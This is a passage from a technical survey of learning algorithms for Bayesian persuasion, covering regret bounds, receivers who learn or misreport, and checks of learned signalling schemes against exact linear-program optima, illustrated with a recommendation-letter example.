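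Relaxing only obedience, while still requiring the exact optimum, doesn't work either. Dughmi and Xu give an example with three states in which the sender wants the third action, which is useful to the receiver only in the third state. Whether the optimal scheme should recommend that action in the second state depends on whether the third state ever occurs. For any fixed number of samples, the third state can be so rare that the samples will probably miss it. This result concerns the worst-case number of samples, and Dughmi and Xu leave open whether the average number could be small.

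### Learning the prior while persuading

Zu and colleagues obtain exact obedience with high probability by assuming that $p_{\min}$ and $r$ are positive. (In the commuter example, both shrink to zero with $\delta$.) Their sender faces a stream of short-sighted receivers over $T$ rounds and sees each round's state. In round $t$, their algorithm, *Robustness against Ignorance*, uses a scheme that is persuasive for every prior within distance $\varepsilon_t$ of the observed state frequencies, where $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log T)/t}$. The algorithm introduced this cautious treatment of the prior, which Wu and colleagues later adopted in OP4.

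The best such scheme can be found by solving a linear program of moderate size. Obedience constraints are linear in the prior, so it is enough to impose them at the corners of this set of priors. The set has at most $|\Theta|(|\Theta|-1)$ corners.

The regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. After $t$ rounds the estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt t$, and the loss from keeping the scheme safe is proportional to that error. The sum of $1/\sqrt t$ over $T$ rounds is about $2\sqrt T$. Full disclosure is just as safe, but its regret usually grows in proportion to $T$.

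No persuasive algorithm can do much better. Zu and colleagues construct a problem with three states and five actions in which the two actions the sender wants are best for the receiver only in very narrow regions of beliefs. The optimal scheme puts its posteriors at the tips of these regions and earns the sender 1 per round. A scheme that must also be persuasive for nearby priors has to put its posteriors far up into the regions, which lowers the sender's payoff by at least $\varepsilon/(8\,r\,p_{\min})$ per round, and regret is then at least of order $\sqrt T$. If an algorithm is sometimes unpersuasive, either the expected number of unpersuasive rounds or the regret in the other rounds must still grow like $\sqrt T$.

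The formal guarantee relies on wide safety margins. Under the recommended setting, the professor is fully honest for roughly the first 950 of 10,000 rounds of letters. In the final round, the professor still allows for an error of 0.10 in the estimated probability of a strong student, although the standard error is only 0.005, and earns 0.53 per round. Allowing for three standard errors instead would earn the professor 0.65, with about a 0.1 percent chance of an unpersuasive scheme in that round.

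Zu and colleagues assume that the receivers don't know the prior either, so they don't have to reject a bad recommendation. They argue that a platform's recommendations should still be persuasive to protect its reputation, since users may check afterwards how good they were.

### Receivers who infer the scheme

Sampling error can also arise on the receiver's side. In the model of Probine and colleagues, the sender knows the prior and commits to a fixed scheme, but the receiver has to infer what the signals mean. In each round the receiver sees a signal, acts, and then learns the true state. Its posterior after a signal is the frequency of each state in past rounds that had that signal.

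In the letter example, such an employer hires a recommended student if at least half of the previously recommended students were strong. At $q=1/2$, exactly half are strong on average, so the record falls short about half the time. A normal approximation gives the professor's expected payoff in a single round after different amounts of experience:

| $q$ | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Employer knows the scheme |
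|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The textbook optimum performs worst of the four schemes, and its performance never recovers. The best $q$ rises as the employer gains experience, because an employer with a longer record can detect a smaller margin.

Probine and colleagues prove a general bound on the loss. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payoff after $k$ rounds falls short of the known-scheme payoff by at most

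$$\sum_\sigma\sqrt{\frac{P(\sigma)}{k}}\;\frac{\nu_\sigma}{d_\sigma},\qquad \nu_\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_\theta\mu_\sigma(\theta)\big(1-\mu_\sigma(\theta)\big)}.$$

Here $P(\sigma)$ is the probability of the signal, $d_\sigma$ is the margin of its posterior, and $\nu_\sigma$ measures how uncertain the state remains after the signal. Halving every margin doubles the bound, and a posterior on a decision boundary makes it infinite. If all signals are equally common and have the same $\nu_\sigma/d_\sigma$, the bound grows like the square root of the number of signals, so four times as many signals need four times as many rounds to keep the bound the same. A signal that reveals the state adds nothing to the bound, since the receiver learns what it means from one example.

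The bound is loose in the letter example. At $q=0.4$ and $k=1{,}000$, it allows a loss of 0.22, but the professor loses about 0.002.

### A game that takes n⁴ rounds to learn

To show how slow learning can be, Probine and colleagues construct the *flower game*, which has $n$ equally likely states. The sender gets 1 if the receiver takes the action that matches the state. The receiver takes a state's matching action only if it thinks that state is the most likely and every other state has probability at least $1/(2(n-1))$. Otherwise it takes one of many decoy actions, which give the sender nothing.

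The best scheme uses $n$ equally common signals. Each raises one state's probability to 1/2 and leaves every other state at exactly the minimum, for a payoff of 1/2. The posterior therefore lies on $n-1$ decision boundaries, and the receiver chooses a decoy if any one of the other states appears too rarely in the record. With four states, for example, a receiver who has seen a signal twelve times avoids the decoys only if each of the three less likely states occurred at least twice, which happens less than a fifth of the time.

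For any scheme whose known-scheme payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, Probine and colleagues prove that reaching within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes a number of rounds of at least order

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\,(\varepsilon+1/n)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1/n$ this is of order $n^4$, so doubling the number of states multiplies the number of rounds needed by 16. About $n^3\log n$ rounds are enough in a comparable Stackelberg game, where the follower learns only one distribution. Persuasion takes longer because the receiver must learn a separate posterior for each signal and sees each signal in only about one round in $n$.

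### Two methods for designing learnable schemes

Probine and colleagues propose two methods for finding a scheme that does well after $k$ rounds. Both use projected gradient steps to search only among persuasive direct schemes.

The first method maximises the expected payoff in round $k$ directly. Enumerating every possible record would take time exponential in the number of states, so the program simulates random records and uses them to estimate how often the receiver takes each action. The randomness also smooths the payoff, because a small change in the scheme only slightly changes the probability of each action.

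Let $P_l$ be the probability that a record of $l$ observations leads to a given action. Its derivative with respect to the probability of state $i$ is $l$ times the probability that $l-1$ random observations, plus one extra observation of state $i$, lead to that action. In the professor example, this measures how often one more weak student on the employer's record would change the hiring decision. The program can also estimate this gradient by simulation, which makes the method a form of *stochastic gradient descent*.

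The second method optimises against a softmax receiver, so it needs no simulated records. The sharpness $\beta$ is a proxy for the receiver's experience and is set lower for a shorter record.

In a flower game with four states, the stochastic-gradient schemes did best up to about 300 rounds. They concentrated the sender's payoff in fewer signals, which the receiver could learn sooner, but this reduced the payoff in later rounds. After about 300 rounds, the softmax schemes performed well. A higher $\beta$ reduced their early payoff somewhat but improved their long-run payoff. The scheme that is optimal for a fully informed receiver did poorly throughout.

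Probine and colleagues tested only the softmax method on the 100 random games mentioned earlier, because the other method was too slow. The softmax method again beat the textbook scheme, but the averages cover only the 60 or so games in which the search always converged.

One test of the stochastic-gradient method used safety alerts in a simulated city with 40 locations and 20 possible incidents. Visitors want to be near the centre but outside the affected area, while the planner wants them as far from the incident as possible. The scheme designed for 100 rounds of experience got nearly all of the planner's payoff from two signals, compared with four under the textbook scheme. It also made the visitors' best destination stand out more clearly from the second best.

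A sender who can change schemes over time can exploit a receiver who relies on past frequencies. Suppose the professor writes honest letters for 300 students, of whom about 100 are strong and get hired. Every student recommended so far has been strong, so the professor can recommend everyone for roughly the next 300 students before half of all recommended students are weak. About 400 of the 600 students get jobs, which is the optimal rate of 2/3, even though the employer never learned a fixed scheme. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* proves that, against a broad class of learning receivers, a sender can do almost as well as the optimum for a receiver who knows the scheme, and gives an example in which the sender does much better.

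## Learning an unknown receiver through repeated interaction

The professor may know exactly how many students are strong but not what the employer believes about them, how much a bad hire would hurt the employer, or how much the employer trusts recommendation letters. Records of past students don't contain this information, so the professor has to infer it from the employer's hiring decisions.

### What an action reveals

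Suppose that a third of all students are strong, as before, but the employer believes that the share is $b$. The professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones. By its own belief, the employer does not lose by hiring a recommended student as long as

$$q\le\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

If the employer hires a recommended student, this threshold is at least $q$, and if it doesn't, the threshold is below $q$. A "reject" letter reveals nothing about the threshold, because it proves that the student is weak and no employer would hire a weak student.

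The professor can find the threshold by binary search, testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time until a recommendation goes out. With $b=0.3$ the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.429, and a professor who knew it could earn 0.619 per round. In the first eight tests below, the loss is the expected total shortfall up to and including the round in which the employer responds to a recommendation:

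| Tested $q$ | Employer's response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | Rejects | 0.93 |
| 0.250 | Hires | 0.24 |
| 0.375 | Hires | 0.06 |
| 0.4375 | Rejects | 0.99 |
| 0.4063 | Hires | 0.02 |
| 0.4219 | Hires | 0.007 |
| 0.4297 | Rejects | 1.00 |
| 0.4258 | Hires | 0.003 |

The total loss is 2.92 from the three bold tests and 0.33 from the five cautious ones. The seventh test is only 0.001 above the threshold, yet its loss is as large as that of any other bold test, whereas the loss from a cautious test shrinks almost to zero as the test approaches the threshold.

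Twenty tests locate the threshold to within a millionth. The professor can then use the lower end of the remaining range. If the search stops at a width of $1/T$, the remaining error adds less than 1 to the regret across all $T$ rounds, so total regret grows like $\log T$.

### Approaching the threshold from below

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use the uneven costs to do better than binary search. Their receiver reacts too weakly to evidence. It replaces the correct posterior $\mu_\sigma$ with

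$$(1-\alpha)\,\mu+\alpha\,\mu_\sigma,$$

which is Tang and Ho's mixture with the prior as the reference belief. The sender knows the prior and the payoffs but not $\alpha$, and learns about it from the receiver's actions.

In the letter example with a correct prior of 1/3 and $\alpha=1/2$, the employer hires only if the true posterior is at least 2/3. The professor's best $q$ is then 1/4, which gives a payoff of 1/2. If $\alpha$ is below 1/4, the employer won't hire a student even if the letter proves the student is strong.

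The algorithm starts from the lowest $\alpha$ at which persuasion is possible and raises its guess in steps of 1/2, which makes the letters bolder. When the employer rejects a recommended student, the algorithm returns to the last guess that worked and squares the step size, so the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Six step sizes are enough for a precision of one millionth, with at most one rejection at each.

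If the range has width $\varepsilon$ at the start of a phase, the step is about $\varepsilon^2$. The phase has at most about $1/\varepsilon$ cautious tests, each losing an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so their total loss is bounded. One rejection adds another bounded loss. Regret therefore grows with the number of phases, which is of order $\log\log T$, and Pan and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a better rate. The problem resembles pricing for a buyer with an unknown valuation, where a price slightly too low loses little but one slightly too high loses the sale.

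The method also works with any finite number of states and actions and runs in polynomial time. The region of posteriors where each action is best depends on $\alpha$, so the algorithm uses only posteriors where the intended action is best for every $\alpha$ not yet ruled out.

### A receiver with a reason to lie

An employer who expects more letters may want to mislead the professor. At $q=0.25$, an employer with $b=0.3$ expects to gain 0.26 by hiring a recommended student. If it refuses once, the professor concludes that the threshold is below 0.25 and writes more honest letters from then on. By the employer's own belief, those letters are worth at least 0.125 per round, compared with 0 at its true threshold, so it recovers the forgone 0.26 within three rounds.

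The waiting period that Li and Lin build into their algorithm makes such lies unattractive. The algorithm records only the receiver's first action after the tested signal. It then keeps the scheme unchanged for $m$ more rounds and ignores what the receiver does in them. If it used those later actions too, the receiver could lie just before the delay ended. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a receiver who discounts each later round by a factor $\gamma$, a lie can gain at most

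$$\frac{\gamma^{m+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, a delay of 65 rounds limits this to 0.01. In the letter example, a delay of 23 rounds is enough to make the refusal at $q=0.25$ unprofitable, even if refusing led to fully honest letters forever. The employer may still lie when it is almost indifferent, but such a lie shifts the estimate only slightly.

A precision of order $1/T$ takes about $\log T$ tests, each with a delay of order $\log T$, so the regret is of order $\log^2T$. With more than two states, the algorithm tests pairs of states, using a signal that only the two states in a pair can produce, and searches for the ratio of the probabilities that the receiver assigns to them. If the same action is best in both states, it compares each with a third state. Some schemes in this phase are unpersuasive. Afterwards, the sender uses a scheme with a small safety margin, much as it would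 with a prior estimated from samples.

This regret bound holds against two benchmarks. The *static* benchmark is $T$ times the one-shot optimum. The *dynamic* one is the most that a sender who knew the receiver's belief could get from a plan for all $T$ rounds. Li and Lin's example has three states with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the receiver gets 1 for choosing the action that matches the state. The sender gets 1, 1/2 and 0 for the three actions, and its one-shot optimum is 0.7.

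Over two rounds with a fully patient receiver, the sender can average a payoff of 0.775 per round. It recommends the first action in every state in round one, then compensates the receiver with better information in round two. A receiver who disobeys gets no further information. An obedient receiver averages 0.5 per round, no more than it would get without signals. In the letter example, a long-run plan has no such advantage, and the two benchmarks are equal.

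The delay fails if the receiver doesn't discount the future. A fully patient employer can act forever as if its belief were lower, and Li and Lin prove that regret must then grow in proportion to $T$. Their proof uses the letter example's payoffs and again compares the employer to a buyer with an unknown valuation. Even if the professor let the employer choose from a menu of schemes, the professor would lose at least 1/16 per round at some belief.

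### Neither prior nor payoffs

In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) consider a sender who knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs. In each round, the sender observes only the state and the receiver's action.

The sender doesn't have to learn the receiver's prior and payoffs separately. Suppose the professor sends some signal with probability $x$ for strong students and $y$ for weak ones, and finds that the employer hires when $y\le x/2$. The same schemes work whether this is because a third of students are strong and the employer's loss from hiring a weak student equals its gain from hiring a strong one, or because half are strong and the loss is twice the gain.

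The algorithm therefore searches over the probabilities with which each state produces a signal. It can't search over posteriors, since they depend on the unknown prior. The boundary between actions $a$ and $a'$ consists of the signals with

$$\sum_\theta\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)\,\mu(\theta)\big[u(a,\theta)-u(a',\theta)\big]=0,$$

and the algorithm learns the products $\mu(\theta)[u(a,\theta)-u(a',\theta)]$ directly, up to a common scale. It has to learn the boundaries exactly, because even a tiny error could hide an action that is best only in a very narrow region, and that action may be the one the sender needs.

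Regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible. Rare signals are one reason for this rate. The sender sees the response to a signal only after sending it, which may take a long time if the states that produce it are rare. The algorithm therefore ignores signals with a probability below about $1/\sqrt T$. Testing the others takes on the order of $\sqrt T$ rounds, and ignoring the rare ones lowers the sender's payoff by about $1/\sqrt T$ per round.

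### A receiver with another source

In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, the sender knows the prior and the payoffs but not the outside source that the receiver also consults. Suppose the employer reads online references, which are positive for 60 percent of strong students and 40 percent of weak ones. If the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $q$ of weak ones, the employer hires every recommended student when $q$ is at most 1/3, only those with a positive reference when $q$ is between 1/3 and 3/4, and nobody when $q$ is above 3/4. The professor does best at $q=1/3$, where the probability of a hire is 0.56, compared with 0.67 if the employer had no references.

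The professor can no longer tell from a single hiring decision which side of a threshold $q$ is on, and has to compare hiring rates separately for strong and weak students. At $q=1/3$ the rate drops from 100 to 60 percent for strong students and from 100 to 40 percent for weak ones. The two drops equal the shares of strong and weak students with a bad reference, so the professor can learn from them how the source works as well as where the threshold lies.

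The general algorithm moves along one line through the space of posteriors and looks for such jumps, of which there is at most one per outside signal. This avoids mapping each region of beliefs separately, when there can be exponentially many. Its regret relative to a sender who knows the source is of order $T^{3/4}$. The paper attributes this rate to the separate exploration phase and the difficulty of estimating action rates at posteriors where some states are very unlikely.

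The method depends on the sender seeing the state. According to the paper, learning from actions alone is generally impossible in related Stackelberg games where the follower's type is hidden.

### Receivers who change every round

In the work described so far, the receiver stays the same in every round. Castiglioni and colleagues introduced online Bayesian persuasion in 2020, in which the receiver's type can change from round to round, in an order that an adversary fixes in advance. The sender knows the prior and the payoffs of every possible type, but not which type comes next. It aims to do nearly as well as the best single scheme in hindsight.

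Suppose lenient employers hire a student who is strong with probability at least 1/2, and strict employers require at least 2/3. With $q=1/4$, the professor persuades both kinds of employer and earns 1/2 per round. With $q=1/2$, the professor earns 2/3 per round from lenient employers and nothing from strict ones, so $q=1/2$ is better only if more than three quarters of employers are lenient.

Under full feedback, the sender learns each receiver's type after the round. Castiglioni and colleagues show that a finite list of schemes always contains the best one in hindsight, so a standard algorithm can shift weight towards the schemes that have done well. With ten states, ten types and five actions, their bound on the length of this list is about $10^{24}$, ignoring constants. Regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of this number, and that logarithm is about 56, but the algorithm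 has to keep a weight for every scheme on the list.

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no algorithm with polynomial running time per round can make average regret approach zero, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Under partial feedback, the sender sees only the receiver's actions, and the original regret bound was of order $T^{4/5}$. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) improves it to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm represents each scheme by its payoffs against the $K$ receiver types and learns in this much smaller $K$-dimensional space. The sender achieves a desired average of these payoffs by choosing at random from at most $K+1$ schemes.

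Their general regret bound for this kind of feedback is $16K^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log T}$ for $K$ types and $T$ rounds. With ten types, the bound exceeds $T$, and so guarantees nothing, until $T$ reaches about four million. The running time can still be exponential. If receivers instead choose from a menu with one scheme per type, Bernasconi and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time per round.

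With several receivers, unknown types make supermodular payoffs harder to handle than submodular ones, reversing the usual order. The hardness of supermodular payoffs carries over to changing types, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a long-run average payoff of any fixed fraction of what the best scheme in hindsight achieves. For submodular payoffs, *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a fraction $1-1/e$.

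### Carrying experience over to similar problems

A professor who has learned to write to one group of employers shouldn't have to start again with a similar group. Turna and colleagues study this kind of *meta-learning* across a series of tasks, each an online persuasion problem with $N$ rounds.

Their method for full feedback takes gradient steps in Bernasconi and colleagues' space of payoffs. If a task starts at distance $D$ from its best point and the step size is $\eta$, regret is at most

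$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta N}{2},$$

which equals $D\sqrt N$ at the best $\eta$. The method starts each new task at the average of the best points from earlier tasks and adjusts $\eta$ as it goes. After many tasks, the average regret per task is of order $\sqrt{NV}$, where $V$ is the variance of the tasks' best points. Reducing this variance by a factor of 100 therefore reduces regret tenfold.

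Under partial feedback, similarity helps in the same way, but the bound has an additional term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of tasks, so halving that term takes 16 times as many tasks. Turna and colleagues tested this method with only two receiver types and 25 tasks of five rounds each. Meta-learning doesn't make the computation easier, since each task still involves the hard problem of persuading several types at once.

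### Why the rates differ

Each rate answers a different question:

| Work | Unknown | Sender sees | Benchmark | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Strength of a biased update | Actions | Best scheme for that bias | $\log\log T$ | Polynomial |
| Li and Lin | Belief of a strategic receiver | Actions | One-shot optimum or best long-run plan | $\log^2T$ | Linear or dynamic program |
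| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Prior and payoffs | States, actions | Best scheme | $\sqrt T$ | Linear programs, but exploration can be exponentially long |
| *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* | Outside source | States, actions | Best scheme for that source | $T^{3/4}$ | Exponential |
| Castiglioni and colleagues | Next receiver's type | Types | Best fixed scheme in hindsight | $\sqrt T$ | Exponential |
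| Bernasconi and colleagues | Next receiver's type | Actions | Best fixed scheme in hindsight | $\sqrt T$ | Exponential without menus |

The two logarithmic rates are possible because the unknown quantities are fixed and every informative action gives a reliable yes-or-no answer. Zu and colleagues' lower bound of $\sqrt T$ does not apply to Li and Lin's setting, where the sender already knows how often each state occurs and only has to learn the receiver's beliefs. Estimating frequencies is slower because halving the error takes four times as much data.

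When types change between rounds, chance alone makes regret grow like $\sqrt T$. Suppose each employer is lenient with probability 3/4, independently of the others. Then $q=1/4$ and $q=1/2$ both earn 1/2 per round on average, and no scheme earns more. After 10,000 rounds, one of the two will have done better by luck, and the best scheme in hindsight will have earned about 12 more than any method on average. After a million rounds, the difference is about 115.

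The constants can matter more than the rates. For a million rounds, $\log^2T$ is 191 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. But Li and Lin's full bound is about 62,000 for the letter example with $\gamma=0.9$ and a professor who knows that the employer gives each state a probability of at least 1/4.

Only Li and Lin's guarantee needs a receiver who discounts the future, because the others assume receivers don't plan ahead. The $T^{3/4}$ result and Bernasconi and colleagues' efficient menu method for several receivers are both limited to two actions. All the results assume the receiver makes no random mistakes, and binary search is especially sensitive to them. Suppose the employer accidentally turns down one recommended student in fifty. If this happens in the test at $q=0.25$, the professor rules out every higher value and loses about 0.12 in each later round.

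Repeating each test a few times would protect against such mistakes. Under a softmax response, however, mistakes become more common as the employer approaches indifference, so tests closer to the threshold need more repetitions.

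## Checking a learned scheme against the exact optimum

Regret bounds come with proofs, but a scheme from a neural network or a gradient search usually doesn't. We can still check such a scheme after training:

1. Compute the probability and the posterior of every signal.
2. Let an exact best responder act after each signal, whatever receiver model the training used.
3. Record the sender's true payoff and the margin of each posterior.
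4. If the signals are recommendations, record the largest obedience violation as a separate score.
5. Bound the optimality gap, using the linear program if it is small enough to solve and an upper bound on its value otherwise.

The first four steps take little compute, roughly 100,000 multiplications with 1,000 states and ten actions. Ravindranath and colleagues follow the second step in their single-buyer networks, which use a softmax choice in training and the exact maximum in testing.

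The obedience violation of a recommendation $a$ is

$$V_a(\varphi)=\max_{a'}\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,\varphi(a\mid\theta)\,\big[u(a',\theta)-u(a,\theta)\big],$$

which is what the receiver would gain on average by switching to the best alternative whenever the scheme recommends $a$. Dividing by the probability of the recommendation gives the gain per recommendation, which is the quantity that Dughmi and Xu limit to $\varepsilon$. It is worth reporting both. If a recommendation occurs 1 percent of the time and following it costs the receiver 0.5, $V_a$ is only 0.005.

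### A letter scheme with q = 0.55

Suppose training ends with a professor who recommends every strong student and 55 percent of the weak ones. Replacing this scheme with full disclosure one time in eleven lowers $q$ to 1/2 and repairs it:

| | Learned scheme | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a recommended student is strong | 0.476 | 0.500 |
| Distance from the decision boundary | 0.024, on the wrong side | 0 |
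| Professor's payoff if the employer obeys | 0.70 | 0.667 |
| Professor's payoff against a best responder | 0 | 0.667 |
| Largest obedience violation | 0.033 | 0 |
| Violation per recommendation | 0.048 | 0 |
| Optimality gap | 0.667 | 0 |

The score of 0.70 shows that the scheme is not persuasive, because no persuasive scheme can earn more than 2/3. The excess equals the obedience violation of 0.033 because the dual multiplier is 1 here. In general, the payoff under assumed obedience exceeds the exact optimum by at most the sum of the violations, each weighted by its dual multiplier.

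Scores above the optimum also occur in published results. In tests with two buyers, the average revenue of Ravindranath and colleagues' networks exceeded the theoretical optimum in 21 of 24 settings. In one setting, revenue was 0.423 and the optimum was 0.404, although the estimated average gain from lying or disobeying was below 0.001. Either small violations raised revenue by much more than their own size, or the search for profitable lies missed some. Ravindranath and colleagues describe these estimates as diagnostics, not certified limits, and leave open whether a design with small violations is close to one with none.

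### Ties can change the score

The repaired scheme gives the professor 2/3 only if the employer hires when indifferent. The professor gets 1/3 if the employer flips a coin and nothing if it rejects. In a computer program, the result may depend on incidental details such as the order of the actions, because a function that returns the first of several equal maxima selects whichever action is listed first.

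Rounding can also change the score. In double-precision arithmetic, a program that stores the share of weak students as 2/3 finds an exact tie at $q=1/2$. If it computes the share as $1-1/3$, hiring looks worse by about $6\times10^{-17}$, and the optimal scheme scores 0. Linear programming solvers also allow small constraint violations, often around one part in a million, so their solutions can fail a strict check.

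A fair comparison uses the same tie-breaking rule for the learned and exact schemes. Adding a small margin to every obedience constraint also removes the ties, provided each recommended action can be strictly best. In the letter example, a margin of 0.0001 lowers the professor's payoff by only 0.0001.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a network outputs $q=0.45$ for half of a set of letter problems and $q=0.55$ for the other half. If the evaluation assumes that receivers obey, the average payoff is 0.667, exactly the optimum, but it is 0.317 when receivers best-respond.

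Even an average of true payoffs doesn't show whether a scheme always loses a little or occasionally fails completely. A professor who always uses $q=0.475$ averages 0.65, and so does one who uses the optimal scheme 97.5 percent of the time and gets nothing otherwise. Yu and colleagues report only average payoffs, so HAIDNet's gap of 0.049 with ten states and two actions could also come from a network that is optimal on 94 percent of instances and earns nothing on the rest.

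It is therefore better to solve each test instance exactly and report the share of failures and the largest gap. The failure rate is also easier to bound statistically than the average violation. Ravindranath and colleagues derive an upper bound on average regret from held-out data, which in persuasion would apply to the average violation. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound from 1,000 test instances at 95 percent confidence is the measured average plus 0.039. The added 0.039 alone is larger than the violation that left the professor with nothing at $q=0.55$. But if none of the 1,000 instances fails, the true failure rate is below 0.3 percent with the same confidence. Both bounds hold only if the test instances resemble those the network will face and were not used to choose the network.

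### Bounding the gap on large instances

When there are too many states for the linear program, we can estimate the dual bound $D(\lambda)$ from a sample, because it is an average over states. For the problem with twenty stocks, we could solve the program on a small sample, keep its 380 multipliers, and average the bound over 100,000 fresh states. The states must be fresh because the multipliers are fitted to the first sample. If the terms of the average lie in a range of width 2, the standard error is at most about 0.003.

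Comparing a good scheme with an upper bound can make it look worse than it is. For the two stocks described earlier, Dughmi and Xu's relaxed program has a value of 2/3, so the optimal scheme, which earns 5/9, appears to fall 0.11 short of the optimum.

Dughmi and Xu's sampling method is also a baseline that needs no training. With the tolerance $\varepsilon$ set to 0, its recommendations are exactly obedient. In the letter example, lists of only ten students, including the real one, give the professor 0.647 on average, which a learned scheme should at least beat.

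With several senders, a linear program can still give an upper bound on the senders' total payoff. Independent schemes are a special case of a joint scheme, so the total in any equilibrium is at most what a single designer could achieve by controlling all the signals. For the seven-firm advertising test of Hossain and colleagues, this program has 128 states and eight actions, or 1,024 variables, if we ignore the random variation in the consumer's tastes. Solving it would show how much, at most, the total payoff from their networks could be improved.

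### When training pays for itself

Training one network takes a time $T$, after which each instance takes $t_{\text{net}}$. Solving an instance exactly takes $t_{\text{LP}}$. The network saves time overall once the number of instances $N$ satisfies

$$N>\frac{T}{t_{\text{LP}}-t_{\text{net}}}.$$

If the linear program is faster per instance, the network never catches up. Yu and colleagues' timings for public signalling give these break-even points:

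| Receivers | Training | Network, per instance | Linear program, per instance | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,082 s | 0.184 s | 0.323 s | about 7,800 instances |
| 10 | 2,174 s | 0.270 s | 4.82 s | 478 |
| 15 | 3,284 s | 0.299 s | 235 s | 14 |
| 18 | 4,030 s | 0.352 s | 84,280 s | 1 |

Although the network appears to make up for its training time on the first instance with 18 receivers, it may save no time compared with the much smaller linear program described earlier, which has 20 candidate posteriors. If that program takes 0.01 seconds, it is faster than the network's reported time. Even if the network took no time per instance, it would need 403,000 instances to make up for its training time.

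Tuning the network adds computing time. Yu and colleagues chose among five layer widths and seven learning rates. Trying every combination would take 35 training runs and raise the break-even point for two receivers to about 270,000 instances.

Checking the schemes takes little time, but a scheme that fails the check may have to be replaced by an exact solution. If this happens for a fraction $f$ of instances, the time saved per instance falls to $(1-f)\,t_{\text{LP}}-t_{\text{net}}$. With two receivers, the saving falls to zero when $f$ reaches 43 percent.

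The comparison should also hold accuracy fixed. The network does not reach the exact optimum, so a fast approximate solver with a similar optimality gap would be a fairer baseline.

### Combining learning with a linear program

A learned model can supply inputs that the linear program lacks. Li and Lin, and Dütting and colleagues, use one for the receiver's belief, while *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* uses one for the outside source. Errors in the learned model can still make the scheme unpersuasive, so all three methods add a safety margin.

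A model could also propose part of the solution and leave the probabilities to the linear program. One suggestion for persuasion is to let a network propose posteriors $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$, add the posteriors that reveal each state, and solve

$$\max_{\tau\ge0}\ \sum_i\tau_i\,\hat v(\mu_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\tau_i\,\mu_i=\mu.$$

Because $\hat v$ uses the exact best response, a proposal on the wrong side of a boundary can't inflate the score. If the network proposes 0.476 and 0.52 in the letter example, the program puts no weight on 0.476 and splits the prior between 0 and 0.52, which earns the professor 0.641. This approach could be useful when there are too many possible signals to list, as with receivers of unknown type.

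The network could also predict which obedience constraints will hold with equality. With 50 actions there are 2,450 constraints, and many may not affect the optimum. The solver would start with the predicted ones, check the rest, add any that the solution violates and solve again. The first solution with no violations is exactly optimal, because leaving out constraints cannot lower the program's value. A bad prediction would therefore slow the solver without making the result less accurate.

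Two methods described earlier divide the work similarly. In Zhang and colleagues' auction experiment, PSRO alternates between training new strategies and solving a small game restricted to the strategies found so far. A linear program can solve this small game exactly if it is zero-sum. Wang and colleagues use a linear program to find the best contract in each region of their network.

Learned schemes can also help researchers find an exact formula. Ravindranath and colleagues studied a data market in which reporting truthfully and following the seller's recommendation must be best for each buyer, whatever the other buyers' types are. No optimal design was known, so they inferred a rule from plots of the learned designs and proved it optimal when the buyers share a belief and there are two states. For example, suppose there are two buyers, their values for a correct decision are uniform between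 0 and 1, and each loses half its value when the other decides correctly. The seller should then fully inform the first buyer if $v_1\ge0.25+0.5\,v_2$, and otherwise tell that buyer nothing new. Later networks can also be checked against this formula.

### Baselines and guarantees by method

Some researchers computed an exact optimum in their experiments, while others compare with it only in a proof:

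| Method | Work | Exact baseline | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search with a softmax receiver | Duboscq and de Gournay | Known optimum in small examples | Best smoothed schemes approach an optimum in most problems; none for the search |
| Schemes for receivers who infer them | Probine and colleagues | Optimal scheme for a receiver who knows it | Limit on the loss after $k$ rounds if posteriors have margins |
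| Network from instance to scheme | Yu and colleagues | Exact optimum in all tests with rational receivers | None for a new instance |
| Network that predicts payoffs | Hossain and colleagues | None; full disclosure and other networks instead | None; random search for profitable deviations |
| Network with learned multipliers | Ravindranath and colleagues | Proven optimal designs, where known | Exact obedience with one buyer, approximate with several |
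| Zero-sum game | Zhang and colleagues | Linear program on 23 games | Convergence to the optimum for the tabular version; none for the deep one |
| Policy gradient | Lin and colleagues | Known optimum for the letters; none on the grid | None for payoff or obedience |
| Linear program on samples | Dughmi and Xu | Exact optimum, in the proof | Payoff and obedience each within $\varepsilon$ |
| Learning the prior | Zu and colleagues | Exact optimum, in the proof | Persuasive with high probability; regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
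| Learning over many steps | Wu and colleagues | Exact optimum, in the proof | Persuasive with high probability; regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms |
| Learning a strategic receiver's belief | Li and Lin | Exact optimum for the true belief, in the proof | Regret of order $\log^2T$ if the receiver discounts the future |
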